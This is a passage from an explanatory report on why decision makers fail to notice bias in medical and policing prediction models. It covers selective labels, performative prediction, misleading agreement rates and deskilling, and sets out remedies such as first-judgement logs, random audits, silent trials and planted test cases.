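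These figures are limited evidence about hospitals or airlines. The tasks included judging political ideology, which is harder to define than a broken bone, and the error rate varied widely between tasks. Both studies assume that results based on human labels are correct, which may not be true. The models in Baumann's study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably label more accurately. But accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong, and a better model can't change how close a result is to that threshold.

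Machine labelling also makes deliberate manipulation easy. By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the instructions, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. A reader who saw only the chosen model and wording would have almost no way to detect this.

Their tests of remedies give some support to using a human-labelled sample. With just 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and machine labels without a correction. This is presumably partly because such a small sample rarely shows any effect, real or not. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

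### Were human labels ever transparent?

Human labelling and review were often not transparent to begin with, so replacing people with machines does not necessarily reduce transparency. For example, labels can depend on how someone phrased the question, and a file of finished labels may not include the question.

Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an experiment in which some people noted whether a photo showed a short skirt, while others judged whether the outfit broke a dress code that banned short skirts. The descriptions implied more violations than the judgements did, and models trained on the descriptions were harsher. Similarly, annotators might flag more traffic photos if asked whether the driver is holding something than whether the driver is breaking the law.

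Human labels can also be biased against particular groups, and if most annotators share a stereotype, a majority vote will repeat it. In *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024) propose detecting such bias by training a model on a person's decisions. The model tends to reproduce that person's bias, which is normally unwelcome, but here it means the model can stand in for the person.

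Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a doctor misses a disease more often in women than in men. It has thousands of the doctor's past decisions but doesn't know which were right. An expert panel has carefully judged a small set of other cases. The hospital trains a model to predict the doctor's decisions. Training can introduce errors, so the hospital adjusts the model until it predicts the doctor's decisions equally well for women and men. It then runs the model on the panel's cases. If the model misses 25% of the diseased women and 10% of the diseased men, the doctor probably has a similar bias.

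This would let a hospital check doctors who never saw the panel's cases. Dong and colleagues report that their method performs at least as well as the alternatives they tested. But the method still relies on the panel and can't reveal a bias the panel shares with the doctor.

Machine labels are easier to recheck in bulk. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans, a task that would have taken people far longer. 96.4% of the new labels matched the old ones, which left nearly 16,000 disagreements. Radiologists reviewed 97 of these and supported the new label in 72. They also reviewed 99 disagreements about enlarged lymph nodes and supported the new label in 91, which suggests a systematic fault in the old labels.

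Checking the disagreements can't reveal errors that both sets of labels share, so the researchers also had people label 100 randomly chosen reports. This audit was still incomplete, because a content-safety filter on the cloud service blocked 12 reports and the model never labelled them.

The claim about transparency is therefore strongest for individual cases. When a patient, driver or airline asks why a record received its label, a language model can write a reason, but that reason may not describe how the model chose the label. If nobody recorded the doubts and disagreements of people who looked at the case, rerunning the software won't recover them.

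Software can make patterns across thousands of records much more transparent than most human labelling did. An organisation can measure how often its software errs in each group, and whether a new version or a reworded instruction changes the results. To do so, it has to keep the original records and the exact version of the model and its instructions, and pay people to label a random sample. An organisation that adopts the software to save money may be tempted to cut that sample too, and would then lose both kinds of transparency.

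## Why do decision makers fail to notice the bias?

People usually fail to notice a model's bias because they would need to see more cases than any one operator sees, or know outcomes that nobody recorded. An operator handles one case at a time and seldom learns what happened to the people the model passed over. A manager receives summaries of thousands of cases, but an average or an agreement rate can look good even when the model performs badly for one group.

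### Too few cases

According to Sánchez, hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how well the scores fit a whole population.

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year with a model's help, and 6 women in every 1,000 have cancer. A tenth of the women belong to group B and the rest to group A. The model misses 10% of the cancers in group A and 20% of those in group B.

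In a typical year, the radiologist's patients include 27 women with cancer in group A and three in group B. The model misses about 2.7 of the 27 and 0.6 of the three. The radiologist will therefore see more than four times as many misses in group A, the group for which the model works better. In about half of all years (0.8³ = 51%), the model misses no cancers in group B.

To detect the bias, the radiologist has to compare the two miss rates and rule out chance. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size if it exists. They also commonly use a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. With nine cancers in group A for every one in group B, the number of cancers needed in group B is

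n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1 + 1/9)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b) + a(1 − a)/9)]² ÷ (b − a)².

Here a is the miss rate in group A (0.10), b is the miss rate in group B (0.20) and p is the overall miss rate (0.11). The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The result is (0.646 + 0.346)² ÷ 0.01, or about 99 cancers in group B. A radiologist who sees three of these a year would need 33 years. A hundred such radiologists who pooled their results would see 300 a year and need about four months.

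This calculation is optimistic. It assumes that cancer is equally common in both groups and that the model, unlike Vara's, never changes. It also assumes that someone eventually finds every cancer the model missed. Even the hundred radiologists might have to wait two years, until the next screening round, to count the misses. A more cautious formula, which doesn't assume equal miss rates in its margin of error, gives about 133 cancers, or 44 years for one radiologist. If the model missed 15% of cancers in group B instead of 20%, even the first formula would require about 360 cancers, or 120 years.

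A pooled record of each woman's group, the model's output and her eventual diagnosis could reveal the gap. A radiologist who thinks the model is fine for group B may be reporting their experience accurately, but that experience is almost no evidence that the model works well for that group.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Pooling doesn't help if the outcomes are missing. With selective labels, an outcome is recorded only after someone decides to test, stop or treat a person. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong because only some patients receive the definitive test.

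Missing outcomes can make a model look most accurate in the group where it is least accurate. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups, A and B, are having a heart attack. Doctors order the definitive test for everyone the model flags. They also test some patients it doesn't flag, but less often in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks that the model flags | 80 | 60 |
| Heart attacks that the model misses but doctors test for | 10 | 4 |
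| Heart attacks that nobody tests for | 10 | 36 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Sensitivity according to the hospital's records | 89% | 94% |

The hospital knows of 90 heart attacks in group A and 64 in group B, and it divides the flagged cases by those totals. A manager who asked for a breakdown by group, which is normally good practice, would conclude that the model works slightly better for group B.

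Without more information, the hospital can only calculate limits on the model's sensitivity. If the model didn't flag another 900 patients in group B and nobody tested them, any number of them could have had heart attacks, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 60/964 (6%) to 60/64 (94%).

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can replace limits with a single estimate if they assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be ill whether or not they were tested, and that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. The first assumption is often doubtful, because doctors choose whom to test partly from what they see and hear, much of which is never recorded.

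The most direct way to reveal the error is to test or follow up a random sample of the patients the model didn't flag. Where that is impractical, evaluators can use differences between decision makers, a method that *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions. If chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees, a doctor who orders many tests will have results for the kind of patient whom a more selective colleague sends home untested. Police have no such results for drivers whom nobody stops, and camera operators have none for the photos that software discards.

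### Biased records can favour the group that suffered the bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that a model trained on biased decisions can have the opposite bias, though many people assume it will have the same one.

Their main example is police searches for contraband. Officers can see things that never enter the data, such as whether someone looks nervous. They search a person if they think the chance of finding contraband is high enough to justify the effort. Biased officers accept a lower chance for Black pedestrians, so they search if

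estimated chance of contraband ≥ c − τ,

where c is the threshold they use for White pedestrians and τ measures their bias.

In an invented example, half the pedestrians in each group look nervous and half look calm. Contraband is carried by 40% of the nervous pedestrians and 10% of the calm ones, so the true rate is 25% in both groups. The officers' search threshold is a 30% chance of contraband for White pedestrians but, because of a 25-point bias, only 5% for Black pedestrians. They therefore search every Black pedestrian but only the White pedestrians who look nervous.

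A data scientist then trains a model that knows each person's race but not whether they looked nervous. Its predictions depend on which label the data scientist chooses:

| What the model learns to predict | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband, assuming that people without a search had none | 20% | 25% |

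With the first label, the model rates Black pedestrians as less risky than White ones, although the true rates are equal. This happens because the officers searched Black pedestrians so indiscriminately that those they searched were an ordinary sample of the population, while the White pedestrians they searched were unusually risky. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that the effect never weakens as the officers become more biased. With either of the other labels, the model inherits the officers' bias.

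The proof assumes that the recorded results are accurate, so it doesn't cover officers who plant evidence. It also assumes that the bias works like a lower threshold and that the data scientist doesn't correct for missing outcomes. Rambachan and Roth don't claim that the resulting model is fair.

If doctors are slow to test one group, the few they do test will tend to have obvious symptoms and a high rate of disease. A model trained only on tested patients would overestimate that group's risk, while a model that counts untested patients as healthy would probably underestimate it.

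A manager who knows that staff used to treat a group unfairly can't tell from that alone which way the model is wrong. The manager also needs to know which label the developers used and how they handled missing outcomes. Comparing the model's predictions with results from people chosen at random for a search or test would then show the size and direction of the error.

### Predictions that change the outcome

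Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead, because people act on predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases in which a prediction can change reality, including the outcome it was meant to predict.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two medical examples. A prediction that a patient will probably die can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra help that prevents the return, which makes a useful prediction look wrong.

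Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients with severe brain injuries will die, but 30 of them would survive with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, all of them die, and the model's recorded accuracy for these patients is 100% instead of 70%. Neither the people at the bedside nor a manager who reviews the outcomes can see the 30 errors.

If most of the 30 patients belonged to one group, the model would be badly biased, but the records would show perfect accuracy in every group. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* addresses this kind of problem in predicting neurological recovery. Where treatment decisions left the outcome unknown, the paper uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect guesses. These estimates are better than treating the deaths as proof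 that the model was right, but the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment.

Successful action can make a sound model look biased. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of every 100 high-risk patients in both group A and group B will return to hospital without help. Nurses phone these patients after they leave. The calls halve readmissions in group A but do nothing in group B, where many patients don't speak the nurses' language. The hospital then records 20 readmissions per 100 in group A and 40 in group B. A manager who compares predictions with outcomes will think that the model exaggerates group A's risk and works perfectly for group B, and may overlook that the calls aren't helping group B.

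Retraining on such records can make matters worse. After the 100 deaths, a retrained model would predict with certainty that similar patients will die. This would give doctors more reason to stop treatment, and the next records would confirm the prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes a model as performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce leaves it unchanged. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, so managers shouldn't be reassured when each new version behaves like the last.

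In the readmission example, a model retrained on the new records would lower its risk estimate for group A from 40% to 20%. The hospital might then stop the calls, and readmissions would rise again. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that selective labels and changed outcomes can also occur together, which makes it harder to identify the cause of an error.

A hospital can detect any of this only if it stores the prediction staff saw, the action they took and the outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether predictions are changing outcomes, which also needs historical records that link the two. The most informative comparison is between patients who had the same predicted risk but received different care. It would still mislead if staff chose the care based on something they knew but didn't record.

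### Averages that hide a group

In the mammography example, the model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B, so a manager would see an overall sensitivity of 89%. Removing the bias would raise that figure by only one point. Even if the model missed half the cancers in group B, the overall figure would still be 86%.

A breakdown of a model's results by group can hide bias, depending on what it measures. One common rule divides a group's rate of favourable outcomes by the rate in the best-treated group and treats a result below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. If a model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 80% in group B, the result is 80% ÷ 90% = 0.89, which passes. But the model misses 20% of cancers in group B, twice the share it misses in group A. Both calculations are correct, and a manager may see only the one that the report's designer chose.

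Better displays can help people notice bias, though perhaps less than users think. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness dashboard with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed the results of an algorithm that suggests job vacancies. The researchers used invented candidates and built common biases into their data. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better.

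Participants' median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43%, even after they had used it. Those who already knew the subject were more likely to feel that they understood the dashboard, but they didn't necessarily understand it better. The home page listed the three groups with the worst overall scores, so participants had more help than most managers get, including those who receive only one overall figure.

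The dashboard also hid the results for small groups and displayed only the group's name, its size and a note that there was not enough data. This protects privacy and prevents people from reading too much into chance differences, but it also hides the results for the groups in which bias is hardest to measure. Group B has three cancers a year, so a single radiologist's dashboard would probably hide its results.

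To notice the bias, a manager would need to see each group's miss rate with its margin of error, and to treat a rate based on too little data as unknown instead of acceptable. If one group's estimated miss rate is 20% but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the manager should collect more cases.

### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Managers often have a record of how frequently operators agreed with the machine, since software can log this. High agreement would be good evidence of accuracy if the operators had judged independently, but operators who saw the advice first may simply have followed it.

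Suppose each case has two possible answers, the machine is right in 90% of cases and the operator alone in 85%, and their errors are independent. They would agree in 78% of cases, and about 1.9% of their shared answers would be wrong. Now suppose the operator copies the machine in a random half of cases and judges independently in the rest. The manager sees agreement rise to 89%, but the error rate among the shared answers more than triples, to about 6.5%.

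Operators can also wrongly treat their own judgement as independent of the algorithm's. Someone who reads "probably benign" before looking at a scan, and then sees nothing alarming, may feel that two opinions agree, when the second depended partly on the first.

A model's bias can spread into decisions that appear to be human. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. An auditor who later compared those decisions with the score could mistake the shared pattern for independent support for the score.

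Agreement between a person and a machine that nothing is wrong deserves particular suspicion. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without a machine's prompts. When the machine had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and contained unusually many errors, but in ordinary practice the log would record each cancer missed this way as agreement between reader and machine.

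A model can also agree with clinicians because it has learned to repeat what they just did, a problem that *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) analyses theoretically. Suppose doctors order a test when they suspect a disease, and the model's data include the order. Their suspicion is right 90% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. If the groups are equally large, the model learns that an order means a 75% chance of disease, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. It then predicts disease whenever a doctor orders the test, which adds no information. Because the model and the doctor agree every time in both groups, their agreement does not reveal that the doctor is wrong four times as often in group B.

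Saving the operator's own answer before the advice appears, as Küper's experiment with dermatologists did, would expose false confirmation. Developers can check whether a model is copying clinicians by using only data from before the clinician acted, as Kamran and colleagues did with the sepsis model.

### Settings that the operator never sees

Some errors come from choices made before decision makers see the output. In the US care-management programme, the developers chose to predict cost, a decision Sánchez describes as "made upstream and invisible to its users". Guerdan and colleagues add that operators sometimes don't know all the data a model uses, either because of company policy or because there is too much of it.

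A threshold can change the size of a bias without any change to the model. Suppose 100 women with cancer in each group receive scores between 0 and 1, and the scores in group B tend to be slightly lower:

| Threshold for an alert | Cancers flagged in group A | Cancers flagged in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 95 | 2 |

A vendor that raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 to reduce false alarms also widens the gap by half. The radiologist would notice only the drop in alerts, which could equally mean that fewer women had cancer. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would nearly close the gap but might produce so many false alarms that radiologists stopped taking alerts seriously.

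The manager may know little more than the operator. If the vendor supplies only a list of alerts, the hospital can't work out how a different threshold would have changed them. As described earlier, Victoria's justice department was for a time unsure which version of its camera software was running.

To find such an error, someone needs the score for every case, including those the software filtered out, and a dated log of each threshold and model version. They can then recalculate each group's miss rate at several thresholds and check whether a change in alerts coincided with a change in the software. Many cancers in women who scored below the threshold will still be missing from the record unless someone has followed up those women.

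### Skills that may fade

An endoscopist can recognise that the AI has missed a growth only if they can still find it without help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) tests for a loss of this ability at four Polish centres.

In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. Because they were taking part in a randomised trial, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done in the three months afterwards on days when the software was off. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

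| | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The effect remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

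A manager who looked only at the period after the software was introduced would see a higher rate with it (25.3%) than without it (22.4%) and might credit the software with the difference. The rate before its introduction was 28.4%, which makes that conclusion doubtful. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may also have overestimated the benefit of such software, if the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

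But the study can't establish that the software caused the decline, because the comparison over time wasn't randomised and conditions changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

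The rate with the software was also lower than the rate before the centres introduced it, although that difference could be due to chance. Both later rates could have fallen because doctors were tired, the mix of patients was different, or doctors had begun to search less carefully whether or not the software was on. The two centres with the highest initial rates declined most, as we would expect if chance had inflated those rates. The number of advanced adenomas per patient barely changed, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but the study was too small to rule this out.

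Published replies disagree about what the result means. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it may reflect "skill reallocation", in which doctors get less practice at the part of a job that a tool does reliably and pay more attention to other parts, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors may wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically.

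Levartovsky and Kopylov also raised the issue of sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth the study did not count. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that skill loss might be greater for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect, but said trials would have to test this. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

A later study found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5%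 and 36.3%.

These results may be consistent with the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors go back to working alone. Their study could also have missed a modest decline. By the usual formula, detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes about 1,376 colonoscopies in each period, but the experienced doctors performed just over 1,000 in each period and the others only 476 in the last.

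Learning with the software may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with the software had better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. However, the comparison was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Fading skill is therefore a plausible reason for failing to notice a model's errors, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other causes. None of these studies tested whether doctors became worse at spotting growths that the software tends to miss, which would be the most direct evidence. To find out, a hospital would need to measure each doctor's detection rate before introducing the software, then measure it both with and without the software afterwards. It can't collect the first rate once its doctors have started using the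 software.

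## What makes the bias visible, and what reduces it?

To see how a model's bias affects human decisions, an organisation needs to know what each operator thought before seeing the advice. It also needs the true answer for a random sample of the cases that the software didn't flag. Reducing the harm is harder. Making people decide before they see the advice has worked in some experiments and failed in others, and explanations help mainly when they make advice easier to check. Measures that make operators reject more wrong advice can also make them reject more correct advice.

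### A log of six cases

The most useful record shows, for each case, the operator's first judgement, the machine's advice, the final decision and, once it is known, the true answer. In this invented log, a radiologist decides whether to recall women for further tests after breast screening.

| Case | Group | First judgement | Advice | Final decision | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Clear | Recall | Recall | Cancer |
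| 2 | A | Recall | Recall | Recall | Cancer |
| 3 | A | Clear | Recall | Clear | No cancer |
| 4 | B | Recall | Clear | Clear | Cancer |
| 5 | B | Clear | Clear | Clear | Cancer |
| 6 | B | Clear | Recall | Clear | Cancer |

If the log contained only the advice and the final decision, cases 4 and 5 would look the same. The first judgement shows that the advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in case 4 but changed nothing in case 5, where the radiologist would have missed the cancer anyway.

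The final decision matches the advice in four of the six cases (67% agreement), but the radiologist changed their answer only twice, once for the better (case 1) and once for the worse (case 4).

Two rates summarise a longer log, and the organisation should calculate both for each group:

harmful switching = negative consultations ÷ cases where the operator was right at first and the advice was wrong

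helpful switching = corrections ÷ cases where the operator was wrong at first and the advice was right.

The radiologist resisted the only wrong advice and accepted the only useful correction in group A, but did the opposite in group B. Six cases are too few to support a conclusion, and a real comparison would need the pooled records of many radiologists.

Some people change their answer on a second look regardless of the advice. To account for this, the organisation can withhold the advice in a few randomly chosen cases and still ask for a second answer.

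If logging a first judgement adds 30 seconds to each examination, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year will spend about 42 hours a year on it, or about four hours if the software asks in only a tenth of cases. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend recording first judgements, partly because they leave a trail for auditors. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. But they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being informative once people are judged by it. For example, a radiologist who fears a bad record could enter "recall" as the first judgement only when certain.

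### Checking cases that nobody flagged

The last column is the hardest to fill in. The radiologist sent home the women in cases 3 to 6, so nobody would know for some time which of them had cancer.

An organisation can fill part of this gap by sending a random sample of unflagged cases to reviewers who haven't seen the software's output. The sample should be drawn from every case the software processed, including those with incomplete records. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that datasets limited to patients with a full set of tests may leave out low-risk lumps, which matter most when the aim is to avoid biopsies. Mixing in some flagged cases also helps, because reviewers who know that the software cleared every case will expect to find nothing.

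Random checks take a lot of work when the condition is rare. In the earlier breast screening illustration, one unflagged examination in about 950 contained a cancer, so 950 extra readings would find about one. Reviewers can find more by checking a larger share of the cases that scored just below the threshold, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards.

Suppose 10,000 of 90,000 unflagged examinations scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find six cancers, then read 1,000 of the other 80,000 and find one. Each of the six cancers represents ten, and the one from the larger set represents 80, so the estimate is 6 × 10 + 1 × 80 = 140 missed cancers. More than half of that total depends on a single case. The hospital would also need a separate estimate for each group.

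The checks can also harm healthy women. An extra 2,000 readings would produce about 130 false alarms at the specificity of the average radiologist in the study by Leibig and colleagues. Some cancers don't show on the images, so the hospital would still have to wait for the next screening round to count them. Traffic photos are easier to check because the correct answer is usually visible in the photo.

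### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, a model processes real cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patients' care. Because the output doesn't influence treatment, a prediction can't help cause the outcome it predicts.

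In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe their model at a Toronto children's hospital, which used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had a blockage that would need surgery. On test images from the original data, a blocked kidney scored higher than an unblocked one 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients while doctors treated them as usual. On these 523 kidney scans, the figure fell to 50%, no better than random scores, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

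The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that blockages were more often on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney made almost no difference. They then found that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the figure rose to about 85%. They retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial, in which it reached 91%.

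They also checked the final model by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found a sensitivity above 90% in every group where they could calculate it, but some groups were tiny. The second trial included only six scans of blocked kidneys in girls. The model caught all six, but its true sensitivity for girls could plausibly be as low as 54%. For children with swelling in both kidneys, the reported sensitivity of 100% came from a single scan.

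A silent trial can also show that the base rate differs from that in the test data. According to *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, 10.1% of the X-ray examinations in a silent run came from patients who deteriorated within four days, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. For a model with 80% sensitivity and specificity, this change alone would lower the positive predictive value from about 50% to 31%.

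The main drawback of silent trials is delay. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months, and no patient could benefit from them during that time. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says US researchers also need ethics approval and a decision on whether the software is a medical device, and must check for bias across groups. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project is still developing guidance for silent trials, and its leader wants them to become mandatory.

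A silent trial can't show how operators will respond to the output. To find that out, a hospital would need to log first judgements after the software goes live.

### Planting test cases

Airport security software tests how screeners respond by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. It then tells the screener whether they spotted the weapon.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar method for AI, in which an organisation plants known errors in the output and records whether the reviewer catches them. A miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They don't report a trial of the method.

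Planted errors are useful for studying bias because the organisation controls where they fall. Real errors may be too rare in a small group to count, but an organisation can plant equal numbers in every group and see whether reviewers catch fewer in one group. It still needs to plant many errors, because a reviewer who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

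Someone must remove each planted error before it affects a patient or driver. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real errors, or reviewers may learn to spot the fakes. If the organisation plants too many, reviewers may start to reject correct advice too.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the advice can reduce the bias as well as record it. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting advice. Another type makes them wait before the advice appears. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance where explanations had failed.

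However, the effect doesn't carry over to every task. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need help most.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, found no clear advantage in showing clinicians a language model's opinion before or after they gave their own diagnosis. Compared with clinicians who had only conventional resources, those who saw the opinion before diagnosing scored 9.9 percentage points higher and those who saw it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher. The gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether deciding first protected anyone from wrong advice.

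Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, cites several studies in which users rated compulsory checks negatively, even though such checks can reduce over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) argues that they can also use up scarce time, become a ritual or strengthen someone's attachment to a mistaken first view. The doctors in Cabitza's experiments who stuck to their own reading when the machine disagreed may show such attachment.

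A hospital could therefore require staff to make a first judgement only in cases where a mistake would be serious and in the random sample it needs for its log. In an emergency, there may be no time for this step.

### Giving a reason for acceptance

Some software, such as Flyways, prompts operators for a reason only when they reject its advice. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a sentence, busy operators have an incentive to accept the advice regardless of its quality.

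In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, whether the figures were right or wrong.

Asking for a reason in both cases would make the effort more equal. A useful reason would give evidence other than the advice, such as "the lump has smooth edges", which a colleague could check against the image. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar prompts for high-stakes decisions, such as asking what evidence would change the operator's mind.

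None of the experiments described here tested whether asking operators to explain why they accepted a recommendation reduces errors. Operators might paste the same phrase into every record. If each reason takes 20 seconds to write, 200 decisions a day would also require more than an hour of typing, so asking for reasons makes more sense in surgery than for routine traffic photos.

### Information in place of a recommendation

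Software can help people decide without recommending an answer. Zhang describes a system that guides pathologists to areas of an image worth examining but doesn't label them as cancer. A redesigned sepsis tool suggests laboratory tests that would make the diagnosis more certain.

Decision support can be designed to help with the work that leads up to a decision, so that the operator doesn't have to reconstruct the reasons for a finished recommendation. Zhang and colleagues interviewed eight airline pilots, who said they wouldn't blindly trust a recommendation but would find it a burden to question every one. The later simulator experiment was too small to show whether highlighted information is safer. Zhang concludes that a recommendation can still be useful near the end of the decision process, which fits the earlier evidence about flight-planning suggestions that appeared too soon.

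Withholding part of the answer can also make it harder to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution.

Highlights can be as biased as recommendations. If software often fails to mark suspicious areas in one group's scans, a pathologist who examines only the marked areas will miss more cancers in that group, even if the software gives no diagnosis.

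### Showing uncertainty

A model can display a confidence score with each answer, which should show the operator which answers to check more closely. Zhang reports that such scores have repeatedly helped people judge when to rely on a model. Trustworthy scores are hard to produce, however, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score.

A confidence figure that is accurate on average can still hide bias. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 80% confidence, 500 for group A and 100 for group B. It is right in 420 cases for group A (84%) and 60 for group B (60%), so its overall accuracy matches the stated 80%. An operator who relies on that figure will trust the answers for group B far too much.

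Advice from an AI that is uncertain may be worse than no advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI separated healthy from abnormal chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but its advice didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The advice helped most when the radiologists were unsure and the AI was confident. When the AI was uncertain, its advice made their performance worse.

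Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This would save work and might avoid the harm from uncertain advice. But if the model were confidently wrong about one group, no clinician would see those patients' images, and the hospital would depend even more on random checks to catch the errors.

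### Explanations that help, and explanations that mislead

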